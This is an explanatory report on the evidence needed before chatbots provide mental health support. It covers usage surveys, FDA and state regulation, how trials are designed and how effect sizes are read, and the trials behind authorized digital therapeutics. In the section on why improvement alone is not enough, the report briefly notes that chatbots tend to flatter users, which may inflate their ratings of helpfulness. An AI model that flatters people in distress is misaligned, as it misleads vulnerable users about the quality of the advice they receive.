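# What evidence should be required before conversational AI provides mental health support

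## Chatbots used for mental health support, and how treatments are tested

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, by text or voice. Many people now turn to chatbots when they feel sad, anxious or lonely, and some use them in place of treatment for depression or an anxiety disorder. Several companies sell chatbots for these uses. Regulators, health services and ethics boards have to decide what evidence a chatbot needs before anyone offers it to people in distress. To do so, they need to know something about the software and about how clinical researchers test treatments.

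### Kinds of chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, responds on any topic, and emotional support is one of its many uses. A purpose-built chatbot is one that its maker designs and offers for mental health support. In a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists typical functions such as teaching people about mental health, guiding them through breathing exercises and supporting them between therapy appointments. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also describes companion chatbots, which companies design for entertainment, relationships, emotional well-being or eldercare, and which can belong to either category depending on what the maker offers them for.

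Chatbots also differ in how they produce their replies. Older ones follow a script. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, picked keywords out of the user's sentences and used them to form questions. Woebot, a mental health program from 2017, sorted each message into a category and answered with text its staff had written in advance. A psychologist can review every reply such a program could give before any patient uses it.

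Nobody can do that with a chatbot built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. The model composes each reply anew from patterns in its training text, and the same message can bring different replies on different days. The developer may also change the model without telling anyone. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited the mental health advice of 41 language models, only five of which came with a dated version that the researchers could hold fixed. Many purpose-built chatbots now run on language models too, which their developers say have had extra training in therapeutic techniques. A good trial of a scripted program is therefore weak evidence for a newer product, even one that teaches the same exercises.

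### How many people use them

The best figures for young Americans come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. By November 2025, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice (the "nearly one-fifth" that GAO reports), equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationwide. Of these users, 42.8% sought such advice at least monthly and 63.3% had told nobody about it. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the share in a similar earlier survey was 13.1%, and the new figure roughly equals the 19.8% who reported counseling from a mental health professional.

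Two polls of US adults, a week apart in early 2026, produced different estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults and found that one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 16% of 1,343 adults had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. The difference in wording probably explains most of the gap. KFF also asked about particular uses and found that 11% of adults had looked up symptoms or general information about a condition, while 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion, which is very close to Pew's figure.

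People turn to chatbots for mental health support more where other help is scarce. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had sought mental health advice from AI, compared with 14% of insured adults, and only 42% of those who had sought it went on to see a mental health professional. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes the trend partly to a shortage of providers and to a payment system that discourages them from accepting insurance. Use is also higher among people in severe psychological distress. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for mental health support, as had almost half of those in severe distress.

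Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support vary widely. The policy brief *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* cites 37% of adults in the United Kingdom and 54% of consumers across ten markets, whereas Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports nearly 3% of adolescents in England. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users and settled on about 27%. Survey method explains much of the variation. Fourteen online polls that did not check who was answering averaged 35.8%, while five that verified their respondents averaged 19%.

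Even the 27% figure should be read with caution, because it averages surveys that aren't comparable. KFF's 16% is a share of all adults, while another survey in the same review reports 49% among language-model users with a mental disorder. Flathers and colleagues point out that most surveys also count crisis help, companionship and searching for a clinic as one activity. The most reliable estimates come from nationally representative US surveys, in which about a fifth of young people and between a tenth and a sixth of adults report using chatbots for mental health support.

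### No authorized product

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, which can include software. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing for its outside advisers, reports that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices that don't use AI. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the FDA had still not authorized a chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up review, but products with that designation can still fail the review.

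None of this makes the chatbots illegal. Most mental health apps are marketed as wellness products, which the FDA does not review. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do.

### What psychotherapy is

Psychotherapy is treatment through conversation with a trained professional. Patient and therapist typically meet once a week for some months, identify the problem, agree on what should change, and practice ways of changing it. In cognitive behavioral therapy, which many mental health chatbots imitate, a patient with depression learns to notice a thought such as "I always fail", check it against the facts, and resume activities they gave up while depressed. A patient with a phobia approaches the feared thing in small steps. Other therapies focus on current relationships, or on patterns that go back to childhood. Researchers disagree about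 how much of the benefit comes from these techniques and how much from common factors, the elements that all therapies share, such as the working alliance between patient and therapist.

A therapist also assesses the patient at the start, watches for signs of worsening, changes the plan when it fails, and answers to a licensing board. A chatbot may comfort someone for an evening without delivering a treatment, so a claim that it treats people needs different evidence from a claim that it comforts them. The product's label is not a reliable guide to which claim applies. Bodner and colleagues suspect that some chatbots already deliver what would count as therapy while their makers deny it to avoid regulation, and that other makers promise therapy with no evidence to support it.

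### How researchers measure symptoms

No blood test exists for depression or anxiety, and most chatbot trials rely on questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. The most common is the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. Participants rate how often over the past two weeks they have been bothered by nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and the scores are added together. The PHQ-8 omits the last question, about thoughts of death or self-harm. The GAD-7 (for generalized anxiety disorder) uses the same scoring for seven symptoms of anxiety.

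| Questionnaire | What it measures | Questions | Range | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Depression | 9 | 0–27 | 10 |
| PHQ-8 | Depression | 8 | 0–24 | 10 |
| GAD-7 | Anxiety | 7 | 0–21 | 10 |

Higher scores mean worse symptoms. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms and is the usual threshold for a closer clinical assessment, but a diagnosis requires an interview. Many trials use the same threshold to decide who can take part.

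Researchers who work online often choose the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts, because there may be nobody available to respond if a participant reports them. This precaution is reasonable, but unless the researchers add another measure of suicidal thinking, they cannot tell whether the chatbot made it better or worse.

### Why improvement is not enough

Suppose that 100 people with an average PHQ-9 score of 15 start using a chatbot, and eight weeks later their average is 10. Some of them would have felt better without the chatbot, because many episodes of depression end on their own within weeks or months, which researchers call natural recovery. The chatbot therefore shouldn't be credited with all 5 points.

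Regression to the mean also lowers the second score. Symptoms rise and fall, and people tend to look for help when theirs are high. Someone whose score drifts between 8 and 16 and who signs up in a week at 16 will probably score lower the next time, with or without treatment. A trial that admits only people above a threshold produces this effect, because some of them qualify on an unusually bad day.

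Expectation also contributes to the improvement people report. Those who believe they are getting help often feel more hopeful and may rate their symptoms as milder. User satisfaction can be misleading too. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice called it somewhat or very helpful, but RAND cautions that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter rather than the quality of the advice.

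A randomized controlled trial deals with most of this. Researchers randomly assign each participant to the treatment or a comparison group and measure both groups at the same times. If the trial is large enough, random assignment makes the groups similar at the start in severity, age and motivation, and in characteristics nobody measured. Natural recovery and regression to the mean then lower both groups' scores by about the same amount, so the treatment is the most likely cause of the difference between them at the end.

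The effect of expectation is harder to remove. A drug trial can hide from patients whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, but people on a waiting list know they aren't using a chatbot. How much a trial proves therefore depends on its comparison group. A sham control, which is a look-alike product without the part meant to treat, can rule out more explanations for an improvement than a waitlist control.

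### Effect size

Now suppose the researchers had assigned another 100 people to a comparison group, whose average score fell from 15 to 12 over the same eight weeks. Three points of the chatbot group's 5-point drop would probably have happened without the chatbot, so the chatbot's effect is the remaining 2 points.

Two points on the PHQ-9 are hard to compare with two points on the GAD-7, so researchers convert the difference into an effect size. They divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 5, then

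d = (12 − 10) / 5 = 0.4

By a rough convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that about 66% of the chatbot group end up with milder symptoms than the average member of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

The same calculation on the chatbot group alone gives 5 / 5 = 1.0, a "large" effect, although the people and the chatbot are the same. Readers who see a large effect size should first check whether it compares two groups or only compares one group with its own earlier scores.

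Even a proper between-group d depends on who took part. If the trial had admitted only people with similar scores, the standard deviation might have been 4, and the same 2-point difference would have given a d of 0.5. The d is also an estimate. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.4, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.1 to 0.7. The chatbot therefore probably helps, but the benefit could be slight or considerable.

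### The steps of the judgment

Someone who has to decide whether the evidence behind a particular chatbot is good enough can take the work in this order:

1. Establish what the maker claims the chatbot does, and for whom.
2. Find out what regulators have required of digital therapeutics, the software products that claim to treat a medical condition.
3. Learn what researchers know about why psychotherapy works.
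4. Ask whether a chatbot helps through anything like the alliance between patient and therapist.
5. Examine how a trial should choose its comparison group, its outcome and its size.
6. Read the results of the chatbot trials with those choices in mind.
7. Work out how the support itself could cause harm.
8. Check how the maker tests for harm before release, and who watches for it afterwards.
9. Decide how much proof to demand, given the claim and the risk.

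## Stating what the chatbot claims to do, and for whom

A trial can show only that particular people, using a particular chatbot for a particular purpose, did better than a comparison group. Suppose a company tests its chatbot on stressed university students and finds that they feel less tense after four weeks. The result supports offering the chatbot to similar students for stress, but not to a 50-year-old with severe depression, however well the researchers ran the trial. Anyone judging the evidence therefore first needs a written statement of what the chatbot is for, who should use it and how closely a clinician supervises.

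The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use (its purpose) from its indications for use (the patients and conditions it is for). The agency's November 2025 briefing includes a good example of a complete claim for an imaginary product: a stand-alone prescription device that treats major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. A reader can check every part of that claim against a trial, including whether the participants had the diagnosis, whether any were also seeing a therapist, and whether a clinician prescribed the device. A slogan such as "supports your mental well-being" cannot be checked because almost any result would be consistent with it.

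### A ladder of claims

Claims about mental health chatbots can be arranged by how much of a clinician's work the chatbot takes over.

| Claim | What a maker might write | Who would notice if the user got worse |
|---|---|---|
| General conversation | "Ask me anything" | Perhaps nobody |
| Wellness coaching | "Build calmer habits" | Perhaps nobody |
| Support between therapy sessions | "Practice what you learned in therapy" | The therapist, at the next appointment |
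| Treatment under a clinician | "Treats major depressive disorder, by prescription" | The prescriber, at follow-up |
| Unsupervised diagnosis and treatment | "Find out if you have depression, and treat it" | Only the chatbot |

When a chatbot is offered for general conversation, the main danger is a bad reply when a user is vulnerable. The maker has not promised any help, so users have less reason to put off seeing a doctor. Makers of wellness coaching chatbots also invite users to come back and follow advice. Some of those who do will have undiagnosed depression, and they may settle for breathing exercises when they need treatment.

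A chatbot that offers support between therapy sessions serves people who are already patients. They are more ill on average, but a therapist has assessed them and will see them again. Splitting care between the chatbot and the therapist creates new risks. The chatbot may contradict the therapist, or the therapist may assume that the chatbot will catch a crisis.

When a maker claims that its chatbot treats a condition, the chatbot can harm users by not working. Someone with depression may stay ill for months while believing they are being treated, a much greater harm than an evening wasted on an ineffective relaxation app. This is the main reason a treatment claim needs proof of benefit as well as proof of safety.

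Without a clinician, errors can also build on each other. A chatbot might mistake bipolar disorder for ordinary depression, choose exercises for depression, and then judge for itself whether they helped. A maker who removes the clinician has to show that the chatbot can also assess patients and notice when they get worse.

The FDA's briefing describes an imaginary device whose claims expand in steps. The device is first available by prescription, then over the counter to people who already have a diagnosis. Next it makes the diagnosis itself, and finally it covers several conditions "related to sadness" in people who may have no disorder. This last step would be a departure, since the digital mental health devices authorized so far are each for a specific condition. It would also be hard to test, because a trial of people who feel sad would mix the bereaved, the lonely and the clinically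 depressed, and a good average result could hide harm to one of these groups.

The ladder ranks products by what their makers promise, not by how much harm the products do. Makers of general-purpose chatbots promise the least, but these chatbots may talk with more suicidal people than any prescription device would, because so many people use them and nobody screens the users.

Age changes the risk at every step. The FDA asked its advisers whether their answers would change for children and adolescents, whom it defines as people aged 21 and younger. Everyone in the survey by McBain and colleagues was in that age group. A trial in adults aged 22 and over provides no direct evidence about that age group. A claim that covers minors should also state whether a parent has to agree and who will be told if a 14-year-old mentions suicide.

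Someone in a manic or psychotic episode may be unable to recognize bad advice, and someone close to suicide may die before getting better advice. A maker can exclude these groups from its claim, but a sentence in the terms of service will not stop them from using the chatbot. The maker should therefore state in its claim how it identifies people the chatbot is not for, and what happens to them next.

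### How US law depends on intended use

Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or other condition, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition, including programs intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and unrelated to diagnosing or treating a condition.

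The result is three groups of products. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025), a law firm's account of the FDA's advisory committee meeting that November, gives the agency's own example of each:

- An app that sends daily motivational tips is not a device.
- An app that offers a daily coping skill to people with diagnosed anxiety may be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules because it sees little risk.
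- An app that provides therapy for a specific psychiatric disorder is a device and needs review before sale.

The agency calls its choice not to enforce "enforcement discretion". It can reverse that choice without a new act of Congress.

The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it, as well as from its label. For example, an app might open with the PHQ-9, tell the user that a score of 14 means moderate depression and start an eight-week course of cognitive behavioral therapy. The agency would have good grounds to call it a device even if the maker's website carried a disclaimer that the app "is not therapy".

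The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), reissued on January 6, 2026, shows how much the wording of a claim matters. Under this guidance, a wellness product must pose little risk to anyone's safety, and its maker must intend it only for general wellness. One kind of wellness claim mentions no disease and can promise relaxation, stress management, better sleep or higher self-esteem. The other kind may name a chronic condition, but only to claim that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it, and only where experts generally accept the connection.

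The guidance applies this distinction to anxiety. The maker of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may write that these habits, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety", but a claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" is not a wellness claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, low-risk software with the first kind of claim falls outside the device definition, while software with the disease-related kind depends on enforcement discretion.

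The 2026 revision changed little for chatbots. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the FDA kept the two conditions and mainly relaxed its policy on wearable sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure. None of the guidance's nine examples is a chatbot.

The FDA's test for low risk also suits objects better than conversation. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or involves a technology that could endanger people without specific controls, such as a laser. A chatbot passes the first two parts, but it is unclear whether a dangerous reply to a suicidal user would make it fail the third. The FDA also recommends considering whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerized behavioral therapy. One could therefore reasonably argue that a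 chatbot delivering a full course of therapy isn't low risk, whatever its maker calls it, but the guidance does not settle the point.

According to the FDA's guidance, a product's inclusion under the wellness policy does not establish that anyone has shown it to be safe or effective. Wellness status therefore gives a health service no evidence that the product helps people.

### The same chatbot under different labels

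Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a language model. Every evening, the chatbot asks users about their mood, helps them check gloomy thoughts against the facts and suggests something active to do the next day. The company is choosing between four descriptions of the chatbot.

| Description | Likely legal position | Proof of benefit the FDA would require before sale |
|---|---|---|
| "Feel calmer" | Not a device, if low risk | None |
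| "Encourages sleep and exercise, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | Wellness product under enforcement discretion, if low risk | None |
| "A coping skill each day for people with diagnosed anxiety" | Device under enforcement discretion | None |
| "Treats depression" | Device that needs review | Clinical evidence, typically from a randomized controlled trial |

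The software is identical in all four cases. A depressed person who downloads the "feel calmer" version gets the same replies as a patient using the version that "treats depression", but only the second company has to prove anything. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to choose the milder wording. AGG's *Paranoid Android*, a law firm's review of the 116 public comments the FDA received for the November meeting, found that clinician groups wanted a clear definition of "therapy" and that some developers supported distinguishing wellness tools from tools that make clinical claims.

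The evidence of benefit can reasonably depend on what the company claims. A company that claims its chatbot helps people feel calmer could measure stress in ordinary adults over a few weeks. If it claims the chatbot treats depression, it would need to study people with a diagnosis, measure their depression and follow them long enough to see whether any improvement lasts. The evidence of safety should instead depend on who will actually use the product. Some people who want to feel calmer will be suicidal, so the company should test how the chatbot responds to suicidal users whichever claim it makes.

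Evaluators should also look for companies that label a product as wellness but cite treatment results to sell it. If a company promises only calm on its website but cites falling PHQ-9 scores in its sales presentation to a hospital, the hospital should judge the product as a treatment for depression and require the evidence a treatment needs.

### When the maker claims nothing

A general-purpose chatbot falls almost entirely outside this system, because users themselves decide to discuss their panic attacks with it. The FDA looks at the intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling, so ChatGPT does not become a medical device when a user asks it for a session of cognitive behavioral therapy. The maker would have a weaker argument that its chatbot is not a medical device if it advertised stories of users who had recovered from depression.

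If nobody has made a claim about how a chatbot affects mental health, a regulator or health service can write one based on how people will use the product. For example, a school may want to give its students a general-purpose chatbot for homework, and some of them will tell it about self-harm at night. The claim to test is that the chatbot responds safely to a distressed 14-year-old with no adult present. The school doesn't need evidence that the chatbot relieves anxiety, because it isn't offering the chatbot for that purpose. If a counselor starts recommending it to anxious students, the school is claiming that the chatbot helps them and needs evidence that it does.

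### What state laws forbid and require

State legislatures have begun to regulate these products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The word "ban" can mislead, because even the Illinois and Nevada laws prohibit different things. Utah and California allow the products but regulate them.

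| State law | What brings a chatbot under it | Maximum penalty | Proof of benefit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2025) | Someone offers it as therapy | $10,000 per violation | None |
| Nevada (2025) | The provider presents it as care, or programs it specifically to give care | $15,000 per violation | None |
| Utah (2025) | It converses as a therapist would, and a reasonable person would expect therapy or help with a condition | $2,500 fine per violation | None, but an optional legal defense involves reviews of efficacy |
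| California SB 243 (2025) | It can meet a user's social needs | None set; injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | None |

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, with or without AI. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. But it exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", so the exemption depends partly on how a company describes its product.

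The act also limits how therapists use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, with the client's written consent if the AI works on a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions. This appears to rule out a chatbot that coaches patients between sessions, even if a therapist follows their progress. Those patients can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody supervises. The act makes no exception for FDA-authorized devices, so a company could prove that its chatbot treats depression and still be unable to offer it as therapy in Illinois.

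The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids AI providers to state or imply that their system can provide professional mental health care, or to call it a therapist, counselor or doctor. They also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a human did it. That wording excludes most general-purpose chatbots, because they aren't programmed specifically for such care. As in Illinois, self-help products are exempt if they don't purport to provide professional care, and clinicians may use AI only for administrative work.

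The bill mentions efficacy once, in its rules for schools. Nevada's Department of Education must write a policy on how school counselors and psychologists may use AI when they work with students, and the policy must include a way to examine the "accuracy and efficacy" of that AI. Companies that sell chatbots to the public have no such duty.

**Utah.** Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a product is a mental health chatbot if it holds the kind of conversation a person would have with a licensed therapist and the supplier represents, "or a reasonable person would believe", that it can provide therapy or help manage a condition. Because the definition doesn't depend only on the company's claims, a disclaimer is less useful to the company than it would be in Illinois. Products that only provide scripted output, such as guided meditations,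 are exempt.

Suppliers must tell users that the chatbot is AI before they first use it, when they return after seven days away, and whenever they ask. Suppliers may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements for other products.

Of these four states, Utah comes closest to requiring evidence. Another provision, the Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots*, gives suppliers a defense if the state accuses them of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing law. To use this defense, a supplier must have filed and followed a written policy that states the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limits. The policy must also describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists and how the supplier tests the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. The policy must provide for regular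 reviews of "safety, accuracy, and efficacy".

The list is sensible but weak as a requirement. Suppliers can ignore it if they are willing to give up the defense. The code does not specify how to measure the risk of ordinary therapy, which the safety comparison depends on. It allows internal audits, requires no controlled trial and sets no minimum benefit, so a supplier could review its chatbot's efficacy every year, find no benefit and still meet the wording of the provision.

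The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, applies to systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, whatever their makers claim. It excludes customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. Because the law depends on what a system can do, it may cover products that laws about therapy miss. Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, a law firm's analysis written before the law passed, warned that it could apply to AI assistants and even to study helpers that encourage students over time.

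SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The law requires them to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thinking, but it doesn't require evidence that the chatbot benefits users.

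A stricter bill would have barred companies from offering a chatbot to anyone under 18 unless they ensured that it could not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations, Newsday reported in October 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors.

In September 2026, Newsom signed a narrower law, supported by OpenAI, that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans and obliges operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Later that month he vetoed SB 903, which, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Padilla, would have prohibited companies from offering therapy through a companion chatbot. The bill had passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0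 (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB903*).

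## What digital therapeutics have had to prove

Unlike the four state laws on chatbots, the FDA requires proof of benefit when a company claims its software treats a psychiatric disorder. Since 2017 it has authorized several such digital therapeutics, most of them apps with fixed lessons and exercises. A company that wanted to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression would start with the same rules, so the evidence behind these apps is the best guide to what the FDA accepts in practice.

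### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and makers can generally sell those in the lowest class without a review. The FDA's November 2025 briefing describes three routes to market for the rest.

| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective, on its own evidence |
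| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with nothing similar on the market | The device is safe and effective under controls that the FDA sets for the new category |
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with something similar on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one, called the predicate |

Substantial equivalence means the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and is as safe and effective. The technology can differ, provided the differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

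A series of these comparisons can link apps for different disorders. In 2017 the FDA authorized reSET, Pear Therapeutics' app for people with substance use disorder, through the De Novo route. Otsuka then used reSET as the predicate for Rejoyn, an app for major depressive disorder that the FDA cleared in March 2024. Click Therapeutics used Rejoyn as the predicate for Motivista, also known as CT-155, an app for schizophrenia that the FDA cleared on July 30, 2026. The agency accepted each comparison because all three apps provide computerized behavioral therapy for a psychiatric disorder.

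The FDA applies extra requirements, called special controls, to every product in the category. Without them, a treatment for schizophrenia could have reached the market by showing equivalence to a product tested in people addicted to cocaine.

### The special controls

The controls for computerized behavioral therapy devices are in a federal regulation, 21 CFR 882.5801. The FDA (2024) explains in its summary of the Rejoyn review how a maker meets them:

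- **Clinical data.** The maker must describe a validated model of behavioral therapy for the disorder and then validate that model as the device delivers it. Evidence that cognitive behavioral therapy works in a clinic is not enough.
- **Software.** The maker must document and test the software, analyze its hazards and show that it effectively implements the therapy.
- **Labeling.** The maker must warn patients and clinicians that the device is neither a stand-alone therapy nor a substitute for medication. Clinicians also receive a summary of the clinical testing.

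The maker of a chatbot built on a language model would struggle to meet the last two requirements. Rejoyn teaches cognitive behavioral therapy in 18 short, fixed lessons, but a chatbot composes new replies, and its maker would have to show that those also stay within the therapy. If the chatbot is meant for people who have no other treatment, the required warning would contradict its purpose.

Such a chatbot would therefore probably need the De Novo route or premarket approval. If the FDA chose De Novo, it would write special controls for the new category, and later makers could use the first chatbot as their predicate. The evidence the FDA accepted for the first chatbot would then affect what later ones had to show.

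### What counts as a suitable sham

The special controls require clinical data but don't specify a comparison group. According to the FDA's briefing, makers typically run a randomized trial with a sham or another active control, because people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo. The briefing says the two groups should match "in all aspects, except for the specific therapeutic element".

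The agency says the sham should match the real product in features such as length and frequency of use, look and feel, and any game mechanics. Staff should receive comparable training for both versions. The maker should also have someone independent evaluate the blinding procedures before the main trial begins, because a sham that participants recognize is little better as a control than a waiting list.

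Rejoyn's trial shows how a sham control works and where it falls short. The app's main exercise trains memory for emotional faces. The control group did a memory exercise with shapes instead, which took the same time and attention. But the sham also left out Rejoyn's 18 therapy lessons, so even if the app had done much better than the sham, the trial could not have shown whether the face exercise or the lessons were responsible.

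For a chatbot it's harder to decide what to leave out, since the conversation itself may be part of the treatment.

### What the authorized apps showed

The FDA based its reSET decision on a 12-week trial with 399 outpatients. One group received usual treatment, and the other received treatment that included a desktop version of reSET. In the last four weeks, 40.3% of the reSET group stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6% of the usual-treatment group. That is an effect size of roughly 0.6, which would be impressive for any addiction treatment.

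The comparison was weak, however. The trial had no sham version of the app, and everyone knew which treatment they were getting. The reSET group could also earn rewards for staying abstinent, a method called contingency management that works well without an app. The trial supports the combination of lessons and rewards, but it can't show how much the lessons contributed.

Otsuka's Mirai trial tested Rejoyn in adults with major depression who were already taking an antidepressant. Researchers randomly assigned 386 people to six weeks of Rejoyn or the sham. The main outcome was the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), on which an interviewer scores symptoms from 0 to 60. The primary analysis included 354 participants who had completed at least one session and had at least one later assessment.

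According to Psychiatric News' *Rejoyn*, the average depression score fell from 28 to 19 in the app group and by about 7 points in the sham group, so most of the improvement happened without the therapeutic content. The difference of about 2 points between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance in the primary analysis. Assuming a standard deviation of 8 or 9 points, which is common in depression trials, the effect size was about 0.2.

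The FDA cleared Rejoyn anyway. *Inside Rejoyn*, an interview-based article, reports that in an analysis done after the trial, more people in the Rejoyn group than in the sham group had a meaningful benefit. According to the FDA's summary, the researchers did not adjust the secondary results for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that some were positive by chance. The case for Rejoyn rests on a small likely benefit and little apparent risk, in patients who also have a doctor and medication.

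Click's evidence for Motivista is stronger. Motivista treats the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and pleasure, which antipsychotic drugs do little to relieve. In the CONVOKE trial, described in the FDA's clearance summary (FDA, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 457 adults who were stable on medication to 16 weeks of Motivista or a control app that required similar daily activity. Interviewers scored the symptoms on a nine-item scale, the CAINS-MAP.

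Scores fell by 6.8 points with Motivista and by 4.2 with the control app. The difference was 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.0 and a p-value of 0.0003. The width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 7.1, so

d = 2.6 / 7.1 ≈ 0.37

About 64% of the Motivista group ended up better off than the average member of the control group. The control app alone accounted for more than 60% of the improvement. The control group used its app on more days than the Motivista group did (80 of 112, compared with 69), so more frequent use can't explain Motivista's advantage.

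The trial provides less evidence about safety and about how long the benefit lasts. Researchers followed participants for at most four weeks after treatment. They excluded anyone with recent suicidal behavior or active suicidal thoughts with a method or intent. Even so, seven people in the Motivista group and four in the control group reported suicidal thoughts or behavior during the trial. These numbers are too small to show whether the app made any difference.

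Antidepressant drugs beat placebo by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so an effect of this size is ordinary in psychiatry. Of the three app trials, the one without a sham control found the largest effect. Anyone comparing a chatbot's results with these should check the control groups before the effect sizes.

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Under Germany's scheme for digital health applications (abbreviated DiGA in German), doctors have been able to prescribe listed apps since 2020, and statutory health insurers have had to pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps to list, normally within three months.

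The maker of an app has to show a "positive care effect". This can be a medical benefit, such as milder depression, or an improvement in how patients receive or manage their care, such as easier access to treatment. The maker needs a comparative study, but the comparison group can be patients who don't use the app, and they don't have to be given a sham version. The study therefore shows what an insurer wants to know, whether patients do better when the app is available, though some of the benefit may come from patients expecting the app to help.

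A maker without a finished study can apply for provisional listing, usually for 12 months, if it submits preliminary data and a study plan. Insurers pay for the app during that period. Many of the early apps entered this way, and BfArM later removed several whose makers had not proved a benefit. Provisional listing gives patients new treatments sooner, but some spend months on one that turns out not to work.

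In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which ones are worth using. In 2025 the MHRA published guidance on when digital mental health software counts as a medical device. This depends on what the maker intends the software to do and how complex its functions are. A digital self-help booklet may not count, but software that uses a patient's answers to choose a treatment probably does.

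Under NICE's evidence standards framework, products with greater potential risk need more evidence. Makers of software that treats a condition must show that it works compared with care relevant to the UK. NICE also runs early value assessments, which let the health service use a promising product while its maker collects the missing evidence. In 2023 it conditionally recommended several online therapy programs for adults with depression or anxiety disorders. Patients use them through the NHS talking therapies service, where a clinician assesses them first and supports them during treatment, and so can notice if the program fails.

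| | FDA, computerized behavioral therapy | Germany, DiGA | UK, NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Typically a sham or active control | Care without the app, or another suitable comparator | Care relevant to the UK |
| Outcome | Meaningful improvement in the disorder, chosen in advance | Medical benefit, or better access to or management of care | Benefits that match the maker's claims, including value for money |
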